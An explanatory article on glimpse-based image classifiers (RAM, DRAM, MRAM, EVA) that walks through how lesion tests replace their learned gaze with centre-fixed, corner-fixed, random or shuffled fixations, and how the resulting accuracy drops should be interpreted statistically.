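# Lesion tests for glimpse-based image classifiers: centre-fixed, corner-fixed, random and shuffled gaze

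## How a classifier that looks through glimpses works

A glimpse-based image classifier is a neural network that labels a picture using only a short series of small crops from it. Each crop is a *glimpse*, the point at its centre is a *fixation*, and the ordered list of fixations on one image is a *scanpath*. The rule that picks the next fixation is the *gaze policy*, which many of these networks learn from the same labelled pictures used to train the classifier. This approach is called *hard attention*. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) contrasts hard attention, which takes some parts of the image and discards the rest, with the soft attention of vision transformers, which give every part of the input a continuous weight.

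A *lesion test* disables or replaces one part of a trained model, here its learned gaze policy, and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting change in performance shows how much that part contributes. The term comes from neurology, where damage to one part of a brain gives evidence of what that part did. *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports such tests on four models, its own and three predecessors. Interpreting the results requires knowing what the gaze is connected to inside each model.

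### One step of the loop

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) set out the recurrent attention model (RAM), whose design later work still follows, in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*. Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models of this family in *FoAViS* and noted that RAM already had all the components of the modern ones: a module that turns a location into a glimpse, an encoder, a memory, a gaze policy and an output for the task.

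At step $t$ the network has a current fixation $l_t$, a pair of coordinates in which (0, 0) is the image centre and (−1, −1) the top left corner. It cuts out a square patch of pixels there. Many versions cut out a second patch around the same point, twice as wide, and shrink it to the size of the first, so that the network receives a sharp *fovea* and a coarser *periphery*. An encoder then turns the pixels and the coordinates into one vector, the glimpse feature $g_t$. The coordinates go in because a crop of a wheel carries no information about where in the picture the wheel was. (An experimenter who forces the gaze elsewhere therefore changes two inputs, the pixels and the coordinates.)

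Next comes the memory. It is a recurrent layer, which carries a vector of numbers, its state $h_t$, from one step to the next and updates it with each new glimpse feature. Two small output layers use the state. One produces a class prediction $a_t$. The other produces a point $\mu_t$ in the image, and the next fixation is a random draw from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) around that point. In symbols:

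$$g_t = f_g(x_t, l_t), \qquad h_t = f_h(h_{t-1}, g_t)$$

$$a_t = f_a(h_t), \qquad \mu_t = f_l(h_t), \qquad l_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \sigma^2)$$

Here $x_t$ is the pixels of the glimpse and $\sigma$ is the spread of the bell curve. RAM keeps $\sigma$ fixed. Each $f$ is a small trained network, and the ones in RAM's image classifiers are very simple. For instance, $f_h$ adds a linear function of the old state to a linear function of the glimpse feature and sets negative values to zero. The loop runs for a set number of steps $T$, and the answer is the class with the highest probability at the last step. By then the network can use earlier glimpses only through what $h_T$ has kept of them.

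Mnih and colleagues checked that the state combines glimpses. They used handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and a patch of 8 by 8, too small to hold a digit. A model with a single, randomly placed glimpse got 42.85% of the test images wrong. The error fell to 6.27% with two glimpses and to 1.29% with six, about the same as the 1.35% error of an ordinary network that received the whole image.

### Why the gaze needs its own training rule

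Ordinary training uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule to compute how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, and then adjusts the weight to reduce the error. Training the gaze this way would require the derivative of the error with respect to the fixation coordinates, but cropping gives no usable derivative because it copies a block of pixels at whole-number positions. Moving the fixation by a hundredth of a pixel usually produces the same block, so the derivative is zero. When the fixation crosses a pixel boundary, the contents of the block jump, so the derivative does not exist there. *Kanerva++* (2021) makes the same point about indexing a matrix, which is typically non-differentiable because it takes a hard crop around an index.

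Softer ways of cropping avoid the problem. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg et al., 2015) computes each output pixel as a weighted average of neighbouring input pixels, so the output varies smoothly with the coordinates and gradients can reach them. *Enriched Deep Recurrent Visual Attention Model for Multiple Object Recognition* uses this method to train a glimpse model by plain gradient descent. RAM and the three models based on it keep the hard crop and train the gaze with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

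REINFORCE needs no derivative through the crop. The network classifies a training image with randomly drawn fixations and receives a reward $R$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then makes the fixations of successful runs more probable and those of failed runs less so. Each run gives a noisy estimate of the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the weights $\theta$, and the algorithm averages these estimates over many runs. The estimate from a single run is

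$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (R - b_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(l_t \mid h_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability density that the policy gives to the fixation it drew, and $b_t$ is a baseline, a learned estimate of the reward to expect. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes it less noisy.

For a Gaussian policy, the derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to the mean $\mu$ is $(l - \mu)/\sigma^2$, so the rule moves the mean towards the sampled location $l$ when $R - b$ is positive and away from it when $R - b$ is negative. Suppose the sampled location is slightly to the right of the mean and the baseline is 0.6. If the answer is correct, $R - b$ is +0.4 and the mean moves right. If the answer is wrong, $R - b$ is −0.6 and the mean moves left. One reward covers the entire scanpath, so a useless fixation in a successful run gets the same kind of credit as the one that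 revealed the telling detail, and only averaging over many images separates them.

The rest of the network is easier to train because the correct label of each training image is known. Mnih and colleagues trained the classifier, memory and encoder by backpropagation on the classification error, and used REINFORCE for the layer that outputs locations. The gaze and the classifier therefore learn together, which matters when a lesion test later separates them. Reinforcement learning is still used to train gaze, as in AdaptiveNN, the model in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025), which pairs a policy network with a value network to decide where to look and when to stop.

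### RAM, DRAM, MRAM and EVA

RAM computes both the class and the next fixation from a single recurrent state. The three later models differ mainly in how they separate these two computations.

Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014), in *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, built the deep recurrent attention model (DRAM) to recognise several objects in one image, such as the digits of a house number. It stacks two recurrent layers. The lower layer receives the glimpses and is used to predict the class, while the upper layer receives the lower layer's state and is used to select the next fixation. Before the first glimpse, a separate context network feeds a coarse version of the whole image into the upper layer to help select where to begin. Ba and colleagues attached the context to the upper layer and the classifier to the lower one to prevent a "short cut", in which the model would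 learn to classify objects from the coarse image without using the glimpses. The coarse image can therefore affect the answer only by changing where the model looks. On images with two digits against a noisy background, and with four glimpses allowed, adding the context reduced DRAM's error rate from 7% to 5%, compared with 9% for RAM.

The multi-level recurrent attention model (MRAM), introduced by Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2025) in *Emergence of Fixational and Saccadic Movements in a Multi-Level Recurrent Attention Model*, reverses the roles of DRAM's two layers, so that the lower layer sets the gaze and the upper layer gives the class. They argue that steering the gaze requires quick decisions from the latest input, while recognition requires slow accumulation of information, and that DRAM assigns these tasks to the wrong layers. They also compute the REINFORCE baseline from both layers'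 states. On small greyscale images of clothing, RAM kept jumping to new places, DRAM stayed within a small region, and MRAM mixed repeated fixations with occasional long jumps. With 12 glimpses, MRAM reached 91.79% accuracy, against 90.19% for RAM and 89.56% for DRAM. They used a single random seed, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence for the design.

EVA keeps MRAM's two layers and adds three parts. The first is a convolutional encoder, the standard kind of network for extracting image features, which processes the fovea. A lighter encoder handles the periphery and the coordinates. When Pan and colleagues trained EVA without the convolutional encoder, accuracy on their main benchmark fell from 79.77% to 62.41%.

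The second addition makes the spread of the fixations variable. EVA computes a prediction error $e_t$ at every step and keeps two running averages of it, $L_t$ with a long memory and $S_t$ with a short memory. Each average moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the newest error, and $L_t$ moves by the smaller fraction:

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + (1-\tau_L)(e_t - L_{t-1}), \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + (1-\tau_S)(e_t - S_{t-1}), \qquad \tau_L > \tau_S$$

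The gap between them sets the spread for the next step:

$$u_t = \left|S_t - L_t\right|, \qquad \sigma_{t+1} = \sigma_{\min} + (\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min})\tanh(\alpha u_t)$$

$u_t$ measures how fast the error is changing, although Pan and colleagues call it an uncertainty signal. If the error stays high for long enough, both averages settle at the same value, $u_t$ goes to zero and the fixations cluster tightly around the proposed point, as they do when the error is steadily low.

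During training, EVA computes its error from the true label. At test time there is no label, so it uses a "self-error" derived from changes in its predictions from one glimpse to the next. Pan and colleagues report that using the self-error in training as well lowers accuracy by about 5%, but their results table shows a drop from 79.77% to 73.78%, which is closer to six points.

The third addition is a gate between the two layers, which regulates how much new evidence reaches the classifier:

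$$\beta_t = \mathrm{clamp}\big((f_{td}(h^2_{t-1}) - \sigma_t) \odot (f_{bu}(h^1_{t-1}) + \sigma_t),\ 0,\ 1\big), \qquad \bar\beta_t = \gamma \bar\beta_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\beta_t$$

Here $h^1$ and $h^2$ are the states of the lower and upper layers, $f_{td}$ and $f_{bu}$ are single-layer networks with non-negative outputs, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and "clamp" limits the result to between 0 and 1. EVA multiplies the new evidence by $1 - \bar\beta_t$ and the upper layer's previous state by $\bar\beta_t$, then passes both to the upper layer. A gate value near 1 therefore mostly keeps the previous state, and a value near 0 mostly admits the new evidence. When $\sigma_t$ is larger than the top-down term $f_{td}$, the product is negative, so $\beta_t$ drops to 0 and $\bar\beta_t$ starts to fall, letting in more new evidence. Because $\bar\beta_t$ is a running average, how EVA treats one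 glimpse depends on the glimpses before it, which may make it sensitive to their order.

The spread $\sigma_t$ both scatters the fixations and adjusts the gate. Imposing a gaze removes only the first effect. Glimpses from the imposed locations still change EVA's predictions, which changes the self-error and therefore the gate, so a lesion of EVA's gaze also disturbs how the model weighs new input. RAM, DRAM and MRAM have no such indirect pathway.

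The models also differ in their training loss. RAM's classifiers answered only at the last step, and MRAM's classification loss compares only the final prediction with the label. EVA's loss sums over all steps, which rewards correct predictions at early steps.

### The shared setting

Pan and colleagues compared the four models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, dog and truck. Every model took 12 glimpses per image, each with a fovea of 8 by 8 pixels and a periphery of 16 by 16. They gave DRAM the same convolutional encoder as EVA and used a random seed of 1 throughout.

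| Model | Layer that sets the gaze | Layer that gives the class | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy with its own gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM | its only layer | its only layer | 0.68 | 61.6% |
| DRAM | upper | lower | 2.25 | 62.2% |
| MRAM | lower | upper | 1.21 | 58.3% |
| EVA | lower | upper | 2.97 | 79.8% |

For comparison, ResNet18, a common convolutional network that processes the full image, reached 78.00% when Pan and colleagues trained it from scratch.

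Twelve glimpses are a lot for such a small image. One fovea covers 64 of the 1,024 pixels, about 6%, so twelve that never overlap would cover three quarters of the image at full sharpness. One periphery covers a quarter of the image, so four well-placed ones would cover all of it. Surprisingly, the older models scored higher without the periphery than they do in the table, with RAM at 62.27%, DRAM at 64.81% and MRAM at 64.18%.

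### The scanpath as a record of evidence

These models are appealing largely because people hope to see how they reach a decision. The usual tools for explaining an image classifier, such as heat maps of important pixels, work after the fact, and Pan and colleagues object that they can be brittle and sometimes misleading. A glimpse model produces its scanpath while deciding. Pan and colleagues' EVA paper calls scanpaths "an auditable record of what evidence was requested to support a decision".

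If the network receives pixels only through its glimpses, a pixel outside all of them cannot have affected the answer. This guarantee depends on the architecture. In Saccader, a hard-attention model, the network that selects the patches has access to the entire image, and Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019) concede that the selection "remains difficult to interpret". DRAM's context network raises a similar difficulty. On CIFAR-10, twelve glimpses can cover most of the picture, so there may be few pixels left to rule out.

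The larger limitation is that a scanpath records which glimpses the network received, but not which ones changed its prediction or whether it would have given the same answer after looking elsewhere. EVA samples its glimpse locations at test time, so the same image can yield different scanpaths. Pan and colleagues show an image that EVA correctly labelled "airplane" in one run and mislabelled "dog" in another. The path evidently mattered for that image, but one example doesn't show how often it does.

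Resemblance to human gaze does not settle the matter either, because of *centre bias*, the tendency of objects, and of human and model fixations, to lie near the middle of the image. In *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*, Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) measured its effect with recordings of people looking at CIFAR-10 pictures. They compared gaze sequences using dynamic time warping, a distance that is lower when two sequences are more alike. A policy that ignores the picture and stares at the centre for all 12 steps scored 702, which was closer to human gaze than the best of their learned policies, at 784.

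A classifier may also rely on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in a dataset but isn't what the task is meant to test, such as a typical background. Blue around the edges of a picture makes "ship" or "airplane" a good guess, and a model with a coarse periphery can detect it from almost any fixation point. Pan and colleagues suspect that models with a wide view rely on such shortcuts instead of gathering evidence step by step. FoveaTer, a transformer with a simulated fovea, offers some support from outside this family of models. Its low-resolution peripheral features contributed most to its accuracy. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* points out that this makes it hard to judge how well the model selects its fixations.

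A scanpath that ends on a car's wheels looks the same whether the network used the wheels to recognise the car or had already classified the image as "automobile" from the grey of the road. Moving the gaze off the wheels and running the classifier again distinguishes the two cases.

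## Replacing the gaze and scoring the result

An experimenter can take over the gaze of a trained glimpse model by interrupting its loop at one point, between the fixation that the network proposes and the crop that it receives next. For one image, the test runs as follows:

1. Load the trained weights and freeze them.
2. Reset the memory to its starting state.
3. At step $t$, cut out the glimpse at an imposed location $\tilde l_t$ and give the network those pixels together with the coordinates of $\tilde l_t$.
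4. Let the network update its memory and propose its next fixation, then discard the proposal.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the network has received all $T$ glimpses, read its final class prediction and compare it with the label.

In the notation of the loop, with $\tilde x_t$ for the patch at $\tilde l_t$, the lesioned model computes

$$\tilde h_t = f_h\big(\tilde h_{t-1},\, f_g(\tilde x_t, \tilde l_t)\big), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max f_a(\tilde h_T)$$

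The model uses its usual trained functions $f_g$, $f_h$ and $f_a$. The gaze layer $f_l$ still runs, but nothing uses its output.

Hassler and colleagues follow this procedure with their own model, also called FoAViS. They replace the gaze policy's output with externally supplied "forced fixations" only at evaluation, without retraining anything.

When the experimenter moves the crop, the coordinates given to the network have to change to match. If the network still received the coordinates the model had proposed, it might get a patch of sky labelled as coming from the middle of the picture, and the drop in accuracy would partly measure its response to that mismatch. The number of glimpses also has to stay the same, because RAM and MRAM learned to answer only after the last glimpse, and stopping early would score a prediction that training never corrected.

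Lesion tests also differ in whether they replace the first fixation. In most of these models the gaze policy does not choose it, because the network has not yet processed any of the image. Hassler and colleagues always leave it at the image centre, so they replace only three of their model's four glimpses. Pan and colleagues replace every glimpse. This difference can affect the result, because when they changed the starting conditions of one trained EVA model, its accuracy changed modestly but systematically. Starting away from the centre led to a longer first movement and wider exploration, and accuracy tended to be higher. A lesion that also moves the starting point therefore changes more than the learned gaze choices.

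### The four replacements

Pan and colleagues compare *predicted gaze*, the scanpath $l_1, \dots, l_T$ that the model chooses for itself, with four imposed ones. With the horizontal coordinate first, and both coordinates running from −1 to 1, the definitions are:

- **Centre-fixed:** $\tilde l_t = (0, 0)$ at every step. This tests how far a view of the middle is enough.
- **Corner-fixed:** $\tilde l_t = c$ at every step, where $c$ is one corner of the image. Pan and colleagues used the top right, $(1, -1)$, to see what happens when the gaze misses the object.
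- **Random:** each $\tilde l_t$ is an independent draw from the uniform distribution over the image, which tests whether the learned choice of locations matters.
- **Shuffled:** $\tilde l_t = l_{\pi(t)}$, where $\pi$ is a random permutation of the step numbers $1, \dots, T$. This tests whether the order matters.

| Replacement | Number of glimpses | Model's own locations | Dependence on the image | Model's own order |
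|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-fixed | kept | replaced by one point | removed | removed, as all glimpses are identical |
| Corner-fixed | kept | replaced by one point | removed | removed, as all glimpses are identical |
| Random | kept | replaced by new points | removed | removed |
| Shuffled | kept | kept | kept | removed |

Centre-fixed and corner-fixed gaze stop the network from choosing where to look, and they also remove variety in the crops. The network receives the same crop twelve times, so it gets no new information about the image after the first glimpse. Random gaze also removes that choice, but it gives the network up to twelve different crops.

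Shuffled gaze requires two passes over each image. In the first, the model selects its own fixations and the experimenter records them. In the second, the experimenter imposes the same fixations in a new order. The model will usually propose different fixations during this second pass, because its memory holds different glimpses at each step, but the test ignores these proposals. The model receives the same pixels in both passes, so coverage, the share of the image that falls inside at least one glimpse, cannot change.

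### Replaying the model's own scanpath

Forcing the gaze takes extra code, and a mistake in that code can itself lower accuracy. A *replay control* checks for this. The experimenter records a model's scanpath and imposes it on the same image in its original order, as in a shuffle without the permutation. The network receives the same pixels and coordinates in the same sequence, so its memory states and final prediction should match those of the original run. EVA should also pass this check, since the earlier predictions that drive its gate and spread would be the same.

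The answers should match image by image. If the total accuracy agrees but hundreds of individual answers have changed, something is wrong and the errors happen to cancel. The comparison must also be with the run that produced the recording, because EVA samples its fixations and a fresh run could give a different answer even if the forcing code were perfect. This problem doesn't arise for FoAViS in the main comparisons of Hassler and colleagues, where it always fixates the most probable location on its map.

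A failed replay is usually caused by a bug. For example, the code may apply each fixation one step late, swap the horizontal and vertical coordinates, or save a location before the model has clipped it to the edge of the image. In EVA, the forcing code might also stop updating the spread $\sigma_t$, which would disturb the gate. If the replay lowers the score by three points, the other lesions may also lower it by a similar amount for reasons unrelated to the gaze.

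Pan and colleagues report no replay result, but their shuffled condition partly makes up for this in two of the models. RAM and DRAM lost only 0.3 points each when the experimenters imposed the models' own fixations in a new order, so the forcing itself can hardly have done much harm. EVA lost 8.5 points under the same treatment. It probably depends more on fixation order, but it also has the most components that forcing could disrupt. A replay would separate the two explanations and take only one more pass over the test images.

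### The four-model comparison

Pan and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, with the change from predicted gaze in brackets.

| Gaze | RAM | DRAM | MRAM | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 61.6 | 62.2 | 58.3 | 79.8 |
| Centre-fixed | 45.1 (−16.5) | 41.6 (−20.6) | 44.1 (−14.2) | 57.6 (−22.2) |
| Corner-fixed | 12.8 (−48.8) | 11.6 (−50.6) | 13.6 (−44.7) | 19.6 (−60.2) |
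| Random | 43.5 (−18.1) | 38.4 (−23.8) | 48.7 (−9.6) | 70.5 (−9.3) |
| Shuffled | 61.3 (−0.3) | 61.9 (−0.3) | 56.9 (−1.4) | 71.3 (−8.5) |

The drops in brackets are a poor basis for comparing the models, because the models' normal accuracies are different distances above chance. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common, so a classifier that ignores the picture still gets 10% of the answers right. RAM's normal accuracy is 51.6 points above that level, and EVA's is 69.8. The problem is worse on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, where Pan and colleagues report an accuracy of 11.26% for RAM. A lesion that removed everything RAM had learned there would lower its accuracy by only about ten points.

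*Retention* corrects for this. It is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the lesion:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{lesioned accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{predicted-gaze accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

Measured by retention, EVA and RAM depend almost equally on moving their gaze. With centre-fixed gaze, EVA's retention is (57.6 − 10) / (79.8 − 10) = 47.6 / 69.8, or 68.2%, and RAM's is (45.1 − 10) / (61.6 − 10) = 35.1 / 51.6, or 68.0%. EVA looks more dependent if only the drop in accuracy is compared, because it loses 22.2 points and RAM loses 16.5.

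The same calculation for every cell, with chance at 10%, gives:

| Model | Centre-fixed | Corner-fixed | Random | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM | 68.0% | 5.4% | 64.9% | 99.4% |
| DRAM | 60.5% | 3.1% | 54.4% | 99.4% |
| MRAM | 70.6% | 7.5% | 80.1% | 97.1% |
| EVA | 68.2% | 13.8% | 86.7% | 87.8% |

Under corner-fixed gaze, the ranking reverses. EVA's drop of 60.2 points is the largest in the comparison, but it also keeps a larger share of its above-chance accuracy than any other model. Under random gaze, MRAM and EVA lose almost the same number of points, but EVA retains 86.7% of its above-chance accuracy and MRAM 80.1%.

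Retention also has a weakness, because it counts every correct answer equally. EVA gets many images right that RAM gets wrong, and those are probably harder on average. If a lesion mostly affects hard images, a more accurate model will have lower retention simply because hard images make up a larger share of its correct answers. One remedy is to compare two models only on the images that both classify correctly with their own gaze, but this requires results for each image, and Pan and colleagues report only totals.

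### Sampling error

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and a different 10,000 would have given slightly different accuracies. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ images it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.40 percentage points for EVA's 79.8% accuracy and 0.49 for RAM's 61.6%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so each accuracy in the comparison is uncertain by up to one percentage point either way.

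A drop is the difference between two accuracies, so the error in each contributes to the error in the drop. If the two runs had used separate sets of images, the standard error of the drop would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For shuffled gaze, that is about 0.7 points for RAM, DRAM and MRAM and 0.6 for EVA. By this estimate, the 0.3-point losses in RAM and DRAM are indistinguishable from zero, MRAM's 1.4-point loss is borderline at two standard errors from zero, and EVA's 8.5-point loss is about fourteen standard errors from zero.

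Retention has a similar error. Under centre-fixed gaze, the error is roughly 0.8 percentage points for EVA and a little over one for the other three models. MRAM's 70.6% is therefore not clearly different from the 68% for RAM and EVA, but DRAM's 60.5% is clearly lower.

These estimates ignore the fact that both runs use the same images. An easy picture of a truck tends to be easy under both kinds of gaze, so much of the luck in the choice of images cancels out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. A paired analysis takes advantage of this by counting only the images whose outcome changed. Let $n_{10}$ be the number that were right with predicted gaze and wrong after the lesion, and $n_{01}$ the number that went the other way. The drop is $(n_{10} - n_{01})/n$, and its standard error is

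$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_{10} + n_{01} - \frac{(n_{10} - n_{01})^2}{n}}$$

MRAM's loss of 1.4 points under shuffling is a net loss of 140 images, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many images changed in each direction. If 240 went from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right, the standard error is 0.18 points and the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 1,570 went from right to wrong and 1,430 from wrong to right, the totals are the same, but the standard error is 0.55 points and the evidence is much weaker.

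In the second case, shuffling changes whether the model is right on 30% of the images, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that order barely affects it. The same doubt applies to the 0.3-point losses in RAM and DRAM, each a net loss of 30 images. If a model samples its fixations, some answers change even between two ordinary runs, so the paired count needs a baseline. The experimenter can run the model twice with its own gaze, count the changes, and compare that count with the number under the lesion.

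### Repeated runs and random seeds

Random and shuffled gaze add another source of random variation to the score. If every image gets a separate draw, good and bad draws largely average out over 10,000 images, and the standard errors above already allow for them. If the experimenter applies one random permutation to the whole test set, its effect does not average out, and a permutation that happens to leave the last few fixations in place might do little damage on every image. Pan and colleagues do not specify which they did, and they give one accuracy for each cell, with no spread over repeated rollouts or permutations.

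*Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* shows how large such a spread can be, with five trials for each of several gaze policies on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. With one random fixation, the version of AdaptiveNN built on a convolutional network scored 66.3%, 65.6%, 66.2%, 66.2% and 66.1%. Across both versions of the model and different numbers of fixations, the standard deviation for random gaze ranged from 0.03 to 0.26 points. If the spread on CIFAR-10 were similar, nearly every drop in the four-model comparison would remain. It may be larger, though, because AdaptiveNN starts with a quick look at the whole picture, which limits the harm from a badly placed fixation, and because it was tested on five times as many images.

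The most serious gap is that Pan and colleagues used a single random seed, so they trained only one network for each design. A network trained from different starting weights could learn a different way of looking, with a different pattern of losses. Testing on more images or rerunning the same network would not reveal this. The comparison is therefore strong evidence about these four networks, but weaker evidence about RAM, DRAM, MRAM and EVA as designs.

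Hassler and colleagues trained each of their models three times with different seeds. They then imposed various gaze policies on the ImageNet models that had learned their own policy, and accuracy under each imposed policy had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.5 points across seeds. If EVA and its predecessors vary as little, only the smallest differences are in doubt. They may well vary more, since Pan and colleagues acknowledge that hard-attention training "remains sensitive to optimization details".

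## Centre-fixed gaze: how much the middle of the image explains

Under centre-fixed gaze, each of the four models in the CIFAR-10 comparison receives twelve copies of one glimpse. The fovea covers the middle 1/16 of the image, and the periphery covers the middle quarter at half the resolution. The models get no input from the other three quarters, yet they kept between 60% and 71% of their above-chance accuracy.

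### What a high score shows

A high centre-fixed score shows that the middle of the image is enough to classify many images. It doesn't show that the model relies on the middle when it chooses its own fixations, because many images contain more than one sufficient clue. For example, a model may normally recognise a truck from its wheels, near the bottom of the image, but still classify it correctly from the side panel when its gaze is fixed on the centre.

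The published totals limit how many images a model can get right under both its own gaze and centre-fixed gaze. EVA gets 79.8% of the images right under its own gaze and 57.6% under centre-fixed gaze. The overlap must be at least 37.4% of the images, because the two sets would otherwise cover more than 100% of the test set, and it can't exceed 57.6%. So EVA also classifies between 47% and 72% of the images it normally gets right correctly from the centre. On at least 22.2% of the test set, or 2,220 images, it was right with its own gaze and wrong with the centre alone.

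### How central the objects are

The score also depends on the dataset. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and the people who assemble datasets often crop around it. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, measured this centre bias in six ImageNet-type datasets. They resized each image to 36 scales and, at each scale, took nine crops centred on the cells of a 3 by 3 grid. For each position, they counted an image as solved if the classifier gave the right label at any of the most useful scales.

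The central position did best on all six datasets, but by very different margins. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored only about 1 to 5 points higher at the centre than at the worst position on ImageNet and on two collections of drawings and other renditions. The gap was about 25 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong, and about 23 on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles. Just enlarging the ImageNet-A images and cropping the middle raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Taesiri and colleagues warn that progress on these two benchmarks may partly reflect models learning to zoom to the centre, rather than learning to recognise objects in unusual forms or poses, which the benchmarks are supposed to test.

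Each position on ImageNet could use its best scale, and when the image is small relative to the crop, a crop centred near a corner still contains most of the picture. The small gap therefore does not mean that ImageNet's objects are scattered around the frame. A glimpse model on CIFAR-10 can't zoom out this way, so its centre-fixed score depends more on where the object lies. The same model could lose much more accuracy on a dataset with objects near the edges.

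### Moving the object

An experimenter can test whether a model relies on objects being in the middle of the image by shifting each picture so that the object is off-centre, then running the model with its own predicted gaze and with centre-fixed gaze. If the predicted gaze follows objects, accuracy should fall only a little with predicted gaze and a lot with centre-fixed gaze. If both accuracies fall by similar amounts, the model probably depended on finding the object in the middle, even if its scanpaths look purposeful.

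Moving objects off-centre is awkward in CIFAR-10 itself, because they fill much of the frame. Shifting a picture by 8 pixels pushes a quarter of it out of view and leaves an empty strip on the other side. The GRID test in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a better template. It pastes a small picture, from CIFAR-10 or one of two other datasets, onto a larger canvas with a textured background. The picture stays the same size and goes either in the central cell of a grid or in a random cell of the outer ring.

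A glimpse model would first need training on canvases of the new size, because its coordinates run from −1 to 1 whatever the size of the image. A gaze layer trained on 32-pixel images would move the gaze twice as many pixels on a 64-pixel canvas.

Chew and colleagues applied the test to CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and process the whole picture at once. The models still recognised objects less accurately in the outer ring. A second test used photographs of one object on, under or beside a piece of furniture, and the models had to choose the answer that named both. All 17 models scored lower when the smaller object was off-centre, by between 17.5 and 56 points. For example, the smaller of two CLIP models from OpenAI scored 62.9% with central objects and 31.9% with off-centre ones. These photographs also vary in object size and context, so the GRID results are better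 evidence for an effect of position.

A model can therefore have trouble with off-centre objects even when it receives all the pixels. Chew and colleagues trace the problem to the step that combines information from the whole image into a single summary. In the cases they examined, parts of the network still carried information about the off-centre object, but the summary no longer contained it.

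For a glimpse model, this means a drop in accuracy on shifted images could have a cause other than its gaze. A further test that forces all twelve fixations onto the picture's shifted centre would help separate the causes. The network would then receive the same pixels as in the ordinary centre-fixed test, apart from any background in the periphery, but with different coordinates. If accuracy falls below the ordinary centre-fixed score, the classifier itself is sensitive to position.

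### Lost exploration or repeated input

A low centre-fixed score is also ambiguous, because the model can no longer explore and its input is of a kind that probably did not occur in training. RAM's fixations are random draws, so twelve identical glimpses would be extremely rare. A memory trained to combine different views may treat twelve copies of a misleading patch as twelve separate pieces of evidence. In EVA, the predictions may also stop changing once the memory settles, which would shrink the self-error and alter the gate.

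The simplest control is to score the prediction after one central glimpse. Let $A_{\text{own}}$ be the accuracy with predicted gaze, $A_1$ the accuracy after one central glimpse and $A_{12}$ the accuracy after twelve copies of it. The drop then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{own}} - A_{12} = (A_{\text{own}} - A_1) + (A_1 - A_{12})$$

The first bracket is the gain from a full scanpath over a single look at the middle. The second is the accuracy lost to repetition, since the copies carry no new information about the image. If EVA scored 60% after one central glimpse, 19.8 points of its 22.2-point drop would come from the missing exploration and 2.4 from repetition. The second bracket could be negative if extra steps help the memory converge on an answer.

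This control suits EVA, which learned to answer at every step. It is a less fair test of RAM and MRAM, whose training corrected only the last answer. For them, a small jitter around the centre works better. The experimenter keeps all twelve steps but moves each fixation at random by up to one pixel in each direction, or 0.0625 in the model's coordinates. Together, the foveas can then cover at most 10 by 10 pixels, or 10% of the image instead of 6%, and the peripheries at most 18 by 18, or 32% instead of 25%. If accuracy recovers by much more than this small increase in coverage could explain, exact repetition caused a large part of the drop. A wider jitter would start to restore the exploration that the lesion is meant to remove.

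Pan and colleagues do not report either control, and their totals are only slight evidence against repetition as the main cause. DRAM stayed within a small region on pictures of clothing, so one might expect it to cope better than RAM with a repeated view. On CIFAR-10, however, it has the lowest centre-fixed retention of the four, at 60.5%. DRAM may behave differently on colour photographs, and the small region it prefers need not be the centre.

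### Starting in the middle and moving on

FoAViS gives a cleaner measure of the value of one central glimpse, because it always starts at the centre and is trained to answer well after every glimpse. On ImageNet, Hassler and colleagues report 58.8% accuracy after the central glimpse alone and 68.5% after four glimpses. Chance is 0.1%, so the central glimpse gives about 86% of the full scanpath's above-chance accuracy.

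This is not directly comparable with EVA's 68% under centre-fixed gaze, because a FoAViS glimpse from the centre reaches every edge of the picture. It samples points densely around the fixation and more sparsely further out, so it is more like a whole image that blurs towards the edges than a small crop. On a test with one digit among five distracting letters on a larger canvas, the central glimpse alone gave 76.4%, which suggests that the model can use much of what lies outside the middle. Three further fixations raised this to 99.4%.

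FoAViS tends to leave the centre after its first glimpse. On ImageNet, its later fixations form a ring around the centre, which makes sense if the first glimpse has already captured the middle in detail. Its gaze is strongly tied to the centre of the image, but a centre-fixed policy would remove most of this behaviour.

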